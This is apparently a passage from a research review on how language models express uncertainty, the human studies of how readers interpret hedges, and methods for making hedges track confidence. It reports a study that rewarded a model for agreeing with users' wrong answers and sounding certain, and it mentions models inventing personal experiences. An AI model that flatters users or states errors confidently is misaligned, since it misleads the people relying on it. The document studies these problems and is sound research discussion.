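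Some training rewards a model for sounding sure as well as for agreeing with the user. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested an exaggerated version of this training on Qwen3-8B. The prompts contained trivia questions, each with a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe. A reply earned +1 for agreeing with the wrong answer, −1 for disagreeing and +0.2 for doing neither. It could earn up to 0.5 more for words such as "definitely" and "absolutely", whether or not the reply was correct.

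This reward directly encourages strengtheners on false claims, but the study did not examine the trained model's prose, which would have been very useful evidence. Sahoo instead gave the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with no user opinion attached, and took the probability of its chosen option as its confidence. The comparison included the original model and a control trained on correct trivia answers.

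| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.060 |
| Trained on correct answers | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.037 |
| Rewarded for agreement and certainty | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.042 |

Rewarding agreement and certainty raised ECE by only 0.006 compared with the original model, despite the word "collapse" in the paper's title. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), and neither was the difference from the control (p = 0.41). Sahoo acknowledges this and uses "calibration collapse" for the state the trend might lead to.

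The last column shows each model's ECE on 800 of the questions, after a correction that readjusted its probabilities using the other 200. Sahoo takes the remaining gap between 0.042 and 0.037 as a sign that the reward did lasting damage. But the original model, which had no such reward, ended with a higher ECE than either, at 0.060, so the corrected results don't clearly show harm.

The result doesn't show that this kind of training leaves calibration intact either, because the study reports no check that the model had become more agreeable. Before training, the model had corrected the user in two of three sample conversations, and the training may not have changed that behavior. The test was also small for the purpose. Sahoo roughly estimates that detecting a change of 0.006 would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions, unless the training had a stronger effect.

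A model could learn to write "definitely" in every answer while the probabilities behind its choices stayed the same. Readers would lose the hedges, but the confidence that Sahoo measured would not change. Even a much larger study of this design would not detect this possibility, which is the one that matters most here.

### Designing a direct test

No published study appears to have trained a character into a model and then compared the model's hedges with its accuracy claim by claim. In a related study of ordinary instruction tuning in August 2026, Proskurina and colleagues knew of no earlier work linking the variety of a model's wording to its stated confidence or calibration.

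A direct test should include several personas, because warmth might affect hedging differently from bluntness or humour. Four characters could be warm, blunt, playful and formal, with descriptions that don't mention certainty. Another could be open about doubt, to test whether candour preserves hedging. A final one, trained to sound certain of everything, would show whether the measures can detect flattening. If they can't, a negative result for the other personas would mean little.

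The training data should start from the untuned model's own answers, to avoid teaching it another model's knowledge and hedges. One model would then rewrite those answers in each persona's voice and in a neutral voice. The neutral version is the essential control because it would have the same content, similar lengths and the same rewriter as the persona versions, leaving tone as the main difference.

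Researchers should make two sets of training data for every voice. In one, the rewriter could change hedges freely, as in the warmth study. In the other, it would have to keep every claim exactly as certain as before. An editing prompt in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* already combines a target style with that requirement. If a persona flattened uncertainty only with the first set, the rewritten data would be the cause, and a developer could correct it. If the persona also flattened uncertainty with the second set, learning the voice would itself be weakening the hedges.

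For the test, each trained model should answer new questions in a paragraph of free text containing several checkable claims. The questions should range from easy to very hard, and only some should resemble the training data, to address Shi and colleagues' objection. Some users should sound sad or hold a wrong belief, since those conditions produced the largest errors in the warmth study. Researchers should keep admissions of ignorance in the results as a separate category.

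Each claim then needs three scores: whether it is correct, how decisive it sounds, and how confident the model is in it, estimated from repeated answers. Researchers would first have to check, as suggested earlier, that tone doesn't affect a judge model's ratings of decisiveness. They could then fit a simple line for each trained model:

> decisiveness = a + b × confidence

As in the earlier formula for steering, a is the general level of certainty and b is the influence of confidence on wording. AUROC would measure discrimination separately. Comparing a persona with its neutral control could produce these patterns, among others:

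| Result for the persona | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Higher or lower a, with b and AUROC unchanged | A level shift |
| Lower b, with AUROC unchanged | Smaller differences in wording, with the order of claims mostly intact |
| Lower b and lower AUROC | Flattening that leaves readers less able to identify errors |
| Same a and b, but more errors | Worse calibration caused by lower accuracy rather than by lost hedges |

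A persona may also change which claims a model makes. If it only led the model to leave out difficult details, it could still seem to have changed the hedging. Researchers should therefore repeat the comparison using only the claims that both versions make. They should also train each version more than once, because differences between two single runs may be due to chance.

The test would need about 2,000 claims from each model to have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in AUROC to 0.65. This estimate uses a standard approximation and assumes that 70% of claims are correct and that the neutral model has an AUROC of 0.70. Claims within the same answer are not fully independent, so the real number would be somewhat higher but still practical.

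A partial test might not need new training. Ibrahim and colleagues have already marked 439,792 answers from their original and warm models for correctness, and they have cold versions of three of those models. Scoring the saved answers for expressed confidence would show whether the warm models worded their new errors as confidently as their correct answers.

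## Experiments on how readers interpret hedging

The harm in losing a hedge depends on whether readers were using it. People respond strongly to hedges when they have little else to judge an answer by. In a simulated trivia task run by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% when it began with "I'm sure it's".

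The finer differences are less reliable. "I'm fairly sure it's" scored 68%, 16 points above "I'm pretty sure it's", though the two mean nearly the same thing. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so four people could account for the gap. Real answers also contain explanations and details, which may influence readers more than the hedge does.

### Wording that matches the model's confidence

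*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, preprint 2024, journal version 2025) tested how readers interpret hedges in longer answers. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 default explanations that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o gave for its answers, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and the small GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

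In the second experiment, another 179 people read explanations in three lengths and three degrees of certainty, with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure". The table compares the readers' estimates with the models' own confidence, which the researchers calculated from word probabilities.

| Model | Source of the confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Model | 0.104 | 0.751 |
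| | Readers, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.589 |
| | Readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | Model | 0.154 | 0.746 |
| | Readers, default explanations | 0.291 | 0.602 |
| | Readers, matched wording | 0.225 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o (small) | Model | 0.141 | 0.781 |
| | Readers, default explanations | 0.165 | 0.593 |
| | Readers, matched wording | 0.111 | 0.689 |

When readers saw the models' default explanations, they generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. For the small GPT-4o, readers' calibration error was close to the model's own, so they had a reasonable idea of how often to trust it, but they were much worse than the model at judging which answers were right.

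How much readers overestimated the model's accuracy depends partly on the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions to cover every level of model confidence, so the trivia model was right on only 63% of them, compared with 85% of a larger sample. A reader who expected its usual performance would have seemed overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the model's own confidence separated the two quite well on the same questions.

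Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved both measures for all three models. The researchers varied the wording regardless of the model's confidence, then kept only the ratings where the two matched, so no reader used an assistant whose wording consistently matched its confidence. For GPT-3.5, they counted "not sure" as a match when the model's confidence was 0.65 or lower, and "sure" when it was above 0.75.

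They chose these cut-offs to give good results on the same ratings, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be with new readers. Averaged across all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, AUROC was 0.649 and ECE was 0.203. Both are still better than for default explanations, so the benefit doesn't depend on finding the best cut-offs.

The explanations also differed in more than their hedges. The low-certainty prompt instructed the model to explain why it was unsure, so its answers often included reasons for doubt, and one ended by endorsing a different option. In a further experiment, 81 people read default explanations that the models had rewritten to sound more or less sure, and matched wording again gave AUROCs of 0.678 and 0.689. The result therefore holds for more than one way of adding doubt, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a single hedge word such as "probably".

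In the unfiltered ratings, where hedges were unrelated to the model's confidence, readers' average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". That is no better than with the default explanations, and possibly a little worse, so varied hedging helps readers only if it matches the model's confidence.

Readers also had more confidence in long explanations than in short ones, but the extra length did not help them tell which answers were right. A talkative character could therefore make all its claims more convincing without using any strengtheners.

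Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates of whether its multiple-choice answers were right, but it did not make the answers they then chose themselves more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to improve on the model, and knowing that a claim is doubtful is more useful to someone who can check it. When participants rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

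### "I'm not sure" or "it's not clear"

A developer who gives an assistant a voice has to decide whether it speaks as "I". In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how this choice affects people's responses to hedging in a preregistered experiment with 404 people. Participants answered medical questions, either unaided or with responses from a fictional AI search engine. Some responses hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") and others impersonally ("It's not clear, but...").

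First-person hedges lowered people's confidence in the system and made them less likely to agree with it. Their own answers became more accurate, apparently because they followed fewer of the system's wrong answers. Hedges can therefore help readers, even though raters slightly prefer unhedged answers in preference data. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

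An assistant with an impersonal, encyclopedic manner might therefore hedge just as often, but its hedges might influence readers less. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because a significant effect for one wording and a non-significant effect for the other don't establish a difference between them. The wordings also differ in meaning, since "I'm not sure" describes the speaker's knowledge, while "it's not clear" can imply that nobody knows. The second is more accurate for a question like why people took the stones to Stonehenge, so a good voice probably needs both.

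### Hedging some claims but not others

A hedge on one claim may also change how people read the claims around it. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley studied this in September 2026 with recordings of a puzzle game. In each game, a person described a puzzle piece, and GPT-4.1 had to pick it out from 24 similar pieces and place it. The person could see the target pattern but not the piece the model had chosen.

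The researchers recruited 210 people in the UK to read the recorded conversations from that person's position. Each participant saw one of five versions. For each placement, participants rated how confident the AI sounded and how likely it was to have chosen the right piece, then decided whether to accept the placement, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. Only about 36% of the placements were right.

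| Version | Confidence the AI conveyed (0–100) | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 85.5 | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Precise description of the piece added | 85.7 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, plus hedges on about half the wrong placements | 58.5 | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, plus hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 56.6 | 60.1% | 50.2% |
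| Original messages, with the board visible | 83.3 | 64.8% | 30.1% |

People accepted right and wrong placements almost equally often with the original messages. The model often repeated the person's vague description, which gave them nothing to check. A precise description reduced acceptance of wrong placements by 21 points, even though the AI sounded no less sure. A confident voice may do less harm when its claims are specific enough for readers to spot a mistake.

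Well-placed hedges helped further. In one version, the researchers used the correct answers to hedge only the wrong placements, which no real assistant could do. People distinguished right placements from wrong ones about as well as those who could see the board. In the more realistic version, the researchers used a separate prompt to ask the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge if the probabilities were spread widely enough.

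The next table compares both kinds of hedging with the version that had only descriptions. Each cell gives the acceptance rate without hedging and then with it.

| Placement | Hedges only on wrong placements | Hedges from the model's own uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with a hedge | 59% → 34% | 57% → 41% |
| Right, with a hedge | None | 87% → 49% |
| Wrong, without a hedge | 51% → 37% | 56% → 62% |
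| Right, without a hedge | 79% → 74% | 69% → 72% |

The fall from 59% to 34% was statistically significant, but the small fall for correct placements was not. When the hedges came from the model's own uncertainty, none of the differences from the description-only version was significant. The largest change was a fall of about 37 points in acceptance of correct placements that the model had wrongly hedged. Poelitz and colleagues report that figure without a significance test.

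On the turns in this study, the model's stated probabilities distinguished right placements from wrong ones no better than chance. About 69% of its hedged placements were wrong, compared with about 64% of all placements. Hedges were therefore almost useless to readers for judging whether a placement was right, but they made the AI sound far less sure.

The rise from 56% to 62% suggests that a missing hedge can make an error more convincing. If readers notice that an assistant hedges when it is unsure, they may take a plain statement as a sign that it is sure. This is a reasonable inference when the hedges are well placed. Suppose that 36 of every 100 placements are right and that hedges mark 32 of the 64 wrong ones. The chance that an unhedged placement is right is then

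> P(right | no hedge) = 36 / (100 − 32) ≈ 0.53

A reader who knew how the hedges worked should therefore raise their estimate from 36% to 53% when there is no hedge. By the same inference, they would also raise their estimate for the 32 errors without hedges. When hedges are placed at random, a missing hedge is uninformative and misleads a reader who relies on it.

The study doesn't establish that readers reasoned this way. Poelitz and colleagues report no test of the six-point rise, and with about 42 people in each group, it could easily be chance. When the researchers hedged only wrong placements, readers had much better reason to infer that an unhedged placement was right, yet acceptance of the unhedged errors fell from 51% to 37%. The hedges may have made people warier of the AI overall, which outweighed any reassurance from a plain statement.

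Accounts of Kim and colleagues' experiment disagree about whether hedges help readers tell correct claims from incorrect ones or just lower their trust. Poelitz and colleagues write that its hedges reduced acceptance without improving accuracy, but the summary of *I'm Not Sure, But* reports that accuracy increased. Poelitz and colleagues' own results show that either can happen, depending on which claims are hedged.

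A character voice could therefore do harm by moving hedges to the wrong claims as well as by removing them. People who saw the model's own hedges distinguished right placements from wrong ones less well (a 10.0-point gap in acceptance) than people who saw only descriptions (a 21.5-point gap), though this difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.14). The participants also judged recorded conversations and couldn't ask the AI anything, which might have made a badly placed hedge less harmful.

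### The same tone throughout

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested the effect of a tone unrelated to accuracy. Each of 800 online workers judged one example, which included a picture and a short text about a moral situation, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the AI's step-by-step reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, introduced a contradiction or invented a detail.

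They then assigned a tone at random. The hedged version used words such as "might" and "perhaps", the neutral version used "likely" and "suggests", and the confident version used "definitely" and "it is evident that". Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
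|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

The confident tone significantly reduced the number of errors people reported but left agreement and trust almost unchanged. A developer who asked users only how much they trusted a new voice would miss this effect.

It's less clear that people became worse at finding errors. Park and colleagues describe the figures as averages over the three types of error, but their other results suggest that the figures also include sound reasoning. People reported errors in about 58% of the flawed examples and 16% of the sound ones. Averaging the three types of error with sound reasoning gives 48%, which is much closer than 58% to the 46% average in the table. Some of the fall could therefore come from fewer false alarms, which would mean a confident tone made people less willing to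 report any error.

Still, the effect was strongest for missing steps, which suggests that people did overlook some real flaws. Missing steps were already the hardest errors to find. People noticed 39% of them, compared with 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details. Readers may have similar trouble noticing that a flattened answer lacks a necessary caveat, because that is also an omission.

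The experiment concerned moral judgments, where people often disagree about the right answer. Each person saw only one example, so the experiment measured first impressions of a confident voice. A regular user might learn to discount the tone, or might get used to it and check the output even less.

### Hedges in different languages

The same degree of hedging can have different effects in different languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 difficult geography questions in their group's language and 30 in English, each with the opening words of an AI's reply. They chose either to use the AI's answer or to look it up later.

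People relied on replies containing a strengthener 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They also relied more on replies with weak or moderate markers in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues suggest that Japanese speakers hedge so routinely that a hedge is a weaker sign of doubt.

GPT-4o followed the same convention when the researchers prompted it to use epistemic markers. In Japanese, 59% of its markers were weak, whereas 96% of its English answers had moderate or strong ones. Despite the extra hedges, the study's estimated risk to readers was higher in Japanese (11.7%) than in English (7.5%). The study calculated this risk by multiplying how often people rely on strengthened answers by how often such answers are wrong. The estimates are rough because the error rates came from academic questions and the reliance rates from geography questions.

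Discounting of hedges can't fully explain why people relied more on hedged answers in Japanese, because they also relied more on strengthened ones. They may have been more willing to use an answer in Japanese however the AI worded it. A smaller gap between reliance on hedged and strengthened answers would be clearer evidence of discounting.

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, November 2026) reports ratings of 560 AI-written answers in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Mandarin and Hindi. Native speakers gave the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to assign to each answer. Japanese readers heard less confidence in the most certain answers than readers of any of the other six languages, while Italian and Hindi readers tended to hear more confidence in the least certain ones.

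This need not conflict with the high reliance on strengtheners in Japanese, because Terranova and colleagues asked how sure the AI sounded, while Rathi and colleagues asked whether people would use its answer. Someone can use a reply despite hearing doubt in it. The two studies also used different people and phrases, so comparing them can't show whether participants did this.

Researchers testing a voice should distinguish how certain a phrase sounds from whether readers act on it. A judge model that rates decisiveness might predict the first correctly but not the second. A developer who translates an assistant's hedges word for word may keep its character but change how much readers rely on it.

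### What a phrase means to different people

Readers of the same language also disagree. In Terranova and colleagues' study, English readers gave ranges for each answer that were about 23 percentage points wide on average. The averages in the other languages ran from 22 points for Italian to 29 for Hindi. For 11.43% of the expressions, the readers' ranges formed separate groups that did not overlap, including 25% of the Japanese expressions, 13.75% of the English ones and 1.25% of the Mandarin ones.

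In most of the English cases, only one person disagreed with the rest. But at least two people disagreed with the majority about "I guess d.", and the same was true of "There's a chance this is correct". Some Japanese readers also disagreed about double hedges. For example, some took a sentence meaning "I can't assert it, but it may be a" to express almost no confidence, while others took it to express low to moderate confidence. Stacking hedges to sound modest can therefore make an assistant's meaning less clear.

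The published results may understate how much readers disagree, because Terranova and colleagues excluded people who gave a highly certain expression a minimum below 40% or a very uncertain one a maximum above 60%. This removes careless answers, but it could also remove people who understand hedges differently from most readers.

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), another large study, shows how much such filtering can matter. Tao, Yeh and colleagues collected five ratings for each of 10,000 expressions written by four leading models. For each level of certainty, they kept only the ratings within one standard deviation of the average from workers who had correctly given refusals a score of 0.

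Just 12,762 ratings, or 26%, passed. If everyone's ratings had followed the same bell curve, about 68% would have passed. The other workers evidently gave much more scattered ratings, though it's impossible to say how much of the scatter came from inattention and how much from real disagreement. Only 1,622 expressions still had the three ratings the researchers required.

The common hedge "I believe" leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Rathi and colleagues had three people rate the certainty of GPT-4o's English phrases from 1 to 7. "I believe it is" fell into the moderate category (ratings from 3 to 5), as did "it is most likely". The raters agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement. In Japanese, a phrase meaning "I think it's" fell into the weakest category.

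People can disagree about the exact meaning of a hedge and still agree that it is weaker than "I'm certain". Steyvers and colleagues checked this by comparing participants' average ratings for the nine combinations of wording and length. The mean correlation between pairs of participants was about 0.55 for the multiple-choice questions and 0.34 for the trivia questions. Readers therefore share a rough sense of which answers sound more confident, but not a precise scale.

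The average English reader attaches a range more than 20 points wide to a single answer, which supports the earlier point that few readers would notice a gap of only 10 points between a well-supported claim and a shaky one. Compression can therefore be almost as serious as complete flattening.

### Hedges that appear everywhere

These experiments offer only indirect evidence of habituation, in which readers learn to ignore a hedge that an assistant attaches to every claim. Park and colleagues showed each person one explanation, too few for a habit to form. Steyvers and colleagues showed each person 40 but mixed all three degrees of certainty, so no single hedge became routine.

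The Japanese results are the closest evidence, but they reflect conventions that people learned from a lifetime of conversation rather than from one assistant. They also show higher reliance on strengtheners, which habituation to hedges doesn't explain.

Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which an AI's stated confidence influenced people's beliefs about whether it was right, but the accuracy they observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted its answers. Someone who often checks an assistant's claims might therefore learn how often it is right when it says "I think".

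A direct test could give two groups the same answers from an assistant with a fixed voice, with hedges only on the doubtful claims for one group and on every claim for the other. Both groups would then read a final set of identical answers, with hedges only on the doubtful claims. If the second group relied on those doubtful claims more often than the first, the constant hedging would have taught them to disregard a useful warning.

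## Attempts to make hedges vary with confidence while the voice stays the same

A fixed voice doesn't have to flatten uncertainty if a developer can make an assistant's hedges vary with its confidence without changing how it otherwise talks. *Reducing Conversational Agents' Overconfidence Through Linguistic Calibration* (Mielke, Szlam and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt to do this with BlenderBot, a chatbot designed for small talk. BlenderBot got only 4.8% of trivia questions right but sounded confident in more than a quarter of its answers.

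The system adds two parts to the original chatbot. The first is a calibrator, a small network that uses the chatbot's internal activations to predict how likely its answer is to be right. It was trained on 50,000 trivia answers marked by a program. The second is a retrained version of the chatbot that rewrites the original answer to sound confident or doubtful, depending on a special marker in its input. The final system produced a confident version when the predicted probability was above 0.375 and a hedged version when it was lower.

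The rewriting took two stages to train. After the first, the chatbot followed the marker but often changed the answer as well. When told to sound confident, it preserved only 57% of the original chatbot's correct answers. In the second stage, its input also included the original answer, and the figure rose to 88%.

The share of confident answers that were right rose from 13.7% to 38.9%, so readers had better reason to trust them. But the new chatbot sounded confident in only 72 of 3,793 answers, compared with 1,062 for the original, and it hedged most of its correct answers along with its wrong ones. Based on these figures, about 28 of its correct answers sounded confident, compared with about 145 of the original's. If each answer is scored only as confident or not, AUROC fell from about 0.77 to 0.57. The calibrator's probabilities closely matched actual success rates, so using more than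 two levels of hedging might have preserved more of their information.

The only evidence on whether the chatbot kept its voice is indirect. After retraining, it predicted the text of its original practice conversations almost as well as before. Its perplexity, a standard measure of prediction, worsened by less than one point. This suggests its small talk changed little, but Mielke and colleagues did not ask anyone whether its trivia answers still sounded like the same chatbot. One of their examples shows that a rewritten answer can differ in more than its hedging. Asked what a garron is (a small, sturdy horse), the original chatbot called it a lizard native to the Americas. The retrained version said it wasn't sure but thought it was a lizard, then added without hedging that Garron is also a town in France.

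### Prompts about self-awareness

Current assistants follow written instructions well enough that a developer can try to get a similar effect without training. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues tried this with a method of the same name. They used a master prompt to have a strong model, GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write system prompts for other assistants. In most versions, these prompts describe the assistant as having "high metacognitive sensitivity", meaning a keen sense of how sure it is. The most effective version also lists hedges with their usual probabilities, such as 0.87 for "highly likely", 0.69 for "probably" and 0.51 for "about even". The assistant receives one of these prompts together with an ordinary request to hedge when uncertain.

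Average cMFG was up to 0.30 higher than with no request to hedge, and up to 0.24 higher than with the ordinary request. The paper's headline figure is an improvement of up to 61%. Accuracy hardly changed. The table gives the scores on PopQA, where Liu and colleagues also tested the list of hedges without the claims about self-awareness. The ranges cover prompts written by the two models.

| Model | Ordinary request | List of hedges only | List plus self-awareness |
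|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The list alone accounts for about half the gain or more, so much of the benefit may come from giving the model a range of phrases to choose from. More seriously, an assistant that made every claim sound fifty-fifty would also score 0.75, the best score in the table, so the answers may just have become less certain in tone throughout.

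Liu and colleagues' human evaluation is more encouraging. Three graduate students who work on language models made 120 comparisons, each between three answers written with a *MetaFaith* prompt and three written with the ordinary request. They judged which set conveyed the model's confidence more helpfully, reliably and informatively, and chose the *MetaFaith* set 83% of the time. Seeing three answers at once let them notice whether the model contradicted itself, which a uniformly soft tone would not have reflected. The abstract calls the other answers "original generations", but their prompt also asked for hedges, so the figure does not measure improvement over an assistant's default behaviour.

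The students did not rate tone or personality. Some of the listed phrases, such as "we believe" and "chances are slight", would sound odd from a breezy assistant. Liu and colleagues also did not test their prompts alongside a character description, which a commercial assistant's system prompt may contain. In early trials, they found no benefit from combining several of the other prompting strategies.

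### Rewriting the finished answer

Another approach lets the assistant answer as usual and adjusts the hedges afterwards. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, did this in five steps:

1. The model answers a question 20 times. A language model groups the answers by meaning, and the first answer in the largest group becomes the one to edit.
2. The share of answers in that group serves as the model's confidence. The researchers also tried word probabilities and the confidence that the original wording conveyed, but agreement among answers worked best.
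3. A formula corrects this confidence, using questions whose answers are known.
4. The system looks up five hedges that convey about the corrected level of confidence.
5. A separate model, GPT-OSS-20B, rewrites the answer with those hedges as a guide.

The correction in the third step is called Platt scaling:

> c′ = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x = w × ln(c/(1 − c)) + b

Here c is the original confidence, c′ is the corrected one, and w and b are numbers chosen to fit the known answers. If 17 of the 20 answers agree, c is 0.85. With w = 0.5 and b = −0.5, the corrected confidence is 0.59, which matches a hedge like "more likely than not".

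When agreement was the signal, rewriting cut the wording's calibration error by 45% to 59%, depending on the dataset. The next table shows how well the wording separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC and averaged over five open models. The last column gives the AUROC of the agreement signal itself.

| Dataset | Original wording | Ordinary request to hedge | Rewritten | Agreement signal |
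|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

Platt scaling keeps answers in the same order as long as w is positive, so it can't have produced the gains in AUROC. The gains came from expressing a signal that the original wording left out. On two of the datasets, the original wording marked errors no better than chance, although the models' repeated answers contained useful information about them. After rewriting, the wording was almost as informative as the signal on MMLU and slightly more informative on TruthfulQA, so better hedging would require a better signal.

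Three small language models, rather than human readers, rated how confident each hedge sounds. The same three rated the rewritten answers, which gives the method an advantage in its own evaluation. Their ratings correlated at about 0.85 with people's ratings on a separate collection of hedged statements, but their prompt included examples from that collection, so some of the agreement comes from those examples.

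Yeh and colleagues told the rewriting model that "we are only adjusting the tone". This treats hedging as the whole of tone, but a developer who wants to keep a character's voice needs the rest of the tone to stay the same. They checked that rewriting preserved an answer's meaning, but did not check whether it preserved the style. The answers were also at most one sentence long, which leaves little room for a voice. One model rewrote the answers of all five models, which may have made them sound more alike.

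### A rewrite that changes only the markers

The Stonehenge answer from the start shows what a stricter rewrite could look like. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.95 that the smaller stones came from Wales, 0.70 that people dragged them overland, and 0.40 that the builders wanted to unite the peoples of Britain. The original answer states all three claims flatly. Two added words are enough to separate them:

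> Oh, this is a good one! Most of the smaller stones came from the Preseli Hills in west Wales. People **probably** dragged them overland to Salisbury Plain. **Perhaps** they wanted a monument that would unite the peoples of ancient Britain.

If readers take a flat statement as 1.00, "probably" as 0.70 and "perhaps" as 0.40, faithfulness changes as follows:

> before: 1 − (0.05 + 0.30 + 0.60)/3 ≈ 0.68
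>
> after: 1 − (0.05 + 0 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.98

The greeting, the rhythm and the other 38 words are the same, so the assistant has kept its voice. Changing only the hedges requires an editor that leaves everything else alone and a separate confidence estimate for each claim, while Yeh and colleagues used one estimate for the whole answer. A developer could limit the hedges to phrases that suit the character, such as "my best guess is" for a chatty assistant and "the most likely explanation is" for a formal one. Readers respond differently to personal and impersonal hedges, so each character's list would need its own ratings.

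### Training for a listener

Training can teach a model to vary its hedges with its confidence, which avoids a second editing step. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trained models on how a listener would respond to their answers. A speaker model gave several answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions, and a listener model decided whether to accept each one. The answer itself was blanked out, so the listener model had to rely on how confident the speaker sounded.

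The training treats it as equally good when the listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. Rejecting a right answer is worse, and accepting a wrong one is worst. Direct preference optimization, which Open Character Training also uses, then makes the better-ranked answers more probable. Since the listener can judge an answer only by its manner, a model must sound surer when it is right to score well.

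Across three models, the listener's AUROC rose by an average of 20.7 points and its calibration error fell by 7.8. The training also helped people, who accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from a trained model in a test with 100 trivia questions, without rejecting significantly more right ones. The trained models also answered "I don't know" more often, so readers miss some answers that would have been right.

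The training changed the model's voice and used it to signal confidence. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that a trained model hedged more when it was unsure, and took on an authoritative tone and added details when it was right. Before training, models had often supported their answers with invented experiences, such as having seen a film in the cinema. Because the trained model's manner varied with its confidence, the experiment shows that training can undo flattening, but not that it can do so within a fixed character.

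Two methods from 2025 have narrower targets. ConfTuner trains a model's stated numerical confidence using a version of the Brier score. This has little to do with style, and a better number may not lead to better hedges in prose. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* fine-tunes a model on its own answers, after adding hedges that match how often those answers agree. Because the hedges are the main addition to the training text, this method is more likely than most to leave the voice unchanged.

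Hedged training data can go out of date, however. In their 2026 paper on hallucinations, Yona and colleagues point out that the right hedge depends on what the model has learned so far. If later training teaches it a fact, an old example that expresses doubt about that fact now trains the model to sound less certain than it should. Character training also changes a model's weights, so it makes sense to finish that training before creating the hedged examples.

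None of these studies measured whether a persona stayed the same, although this would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could apply each remedy to an assistant with a distinct character, remove the epistemic markers from its answers, and ask judges to tell the treated answers from the untreated ones. If the judges did no better than chance, the remedy would have changed little except the markers.

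### Confidence on unfamiliar subjects

All these methods depend on a good estimate of how likely the model is to be right. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (September 2026) examined what models learn when trained to produce this estimate. They gave ten open models multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. Before training, the models' stated chances of answering correctly were almost unrelated to their actual accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73.

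The first figure is a number that the model wrote, while the second comes from a probe of its internal activations. The training also left the adapted models unable to answer questions. So the models did not learn to say how sure they were. The result shows that training can extract a much better estimate from a model, but a developer would still have to put that estimate into words, perhaps by rewriting the answers of an unmodified copy.

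The estimate also tracked different things in different subjects. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on some kinds of arithmetic and tested on a closely related kind, its estimates correlated at 0.99 with its accuracy. On medical topics outside its training, they correlated at 0.81 with accuracy but at 0.94 with consistency, which is how strongly the model favours one option, right or wrong. Some of the worst overestimates were for questions on which the model reliably chose the same wrong option.

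Yax and colleagues found this pattern across models and datasets. Consistency was a usable guide everywhere, while estimates of actual accuracy held only for questions similar to the training questions. Hedges based on such an estimate would work best on familiar subjects. On new ones, they would still mark answers that change between attempts, but miss errors the model makes every time.

This is compatible with Yeh and colleagues' finding that a correction they fitted on one dataset also reduced calibration error on the others. Their models were overconfident on all three datasets, so lowering confidence overall helped on each. A correction to the overall confidence level can transfer to a new subject even when the ability to spot particular errors doesn't.

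### Faithful uncertainty and trust

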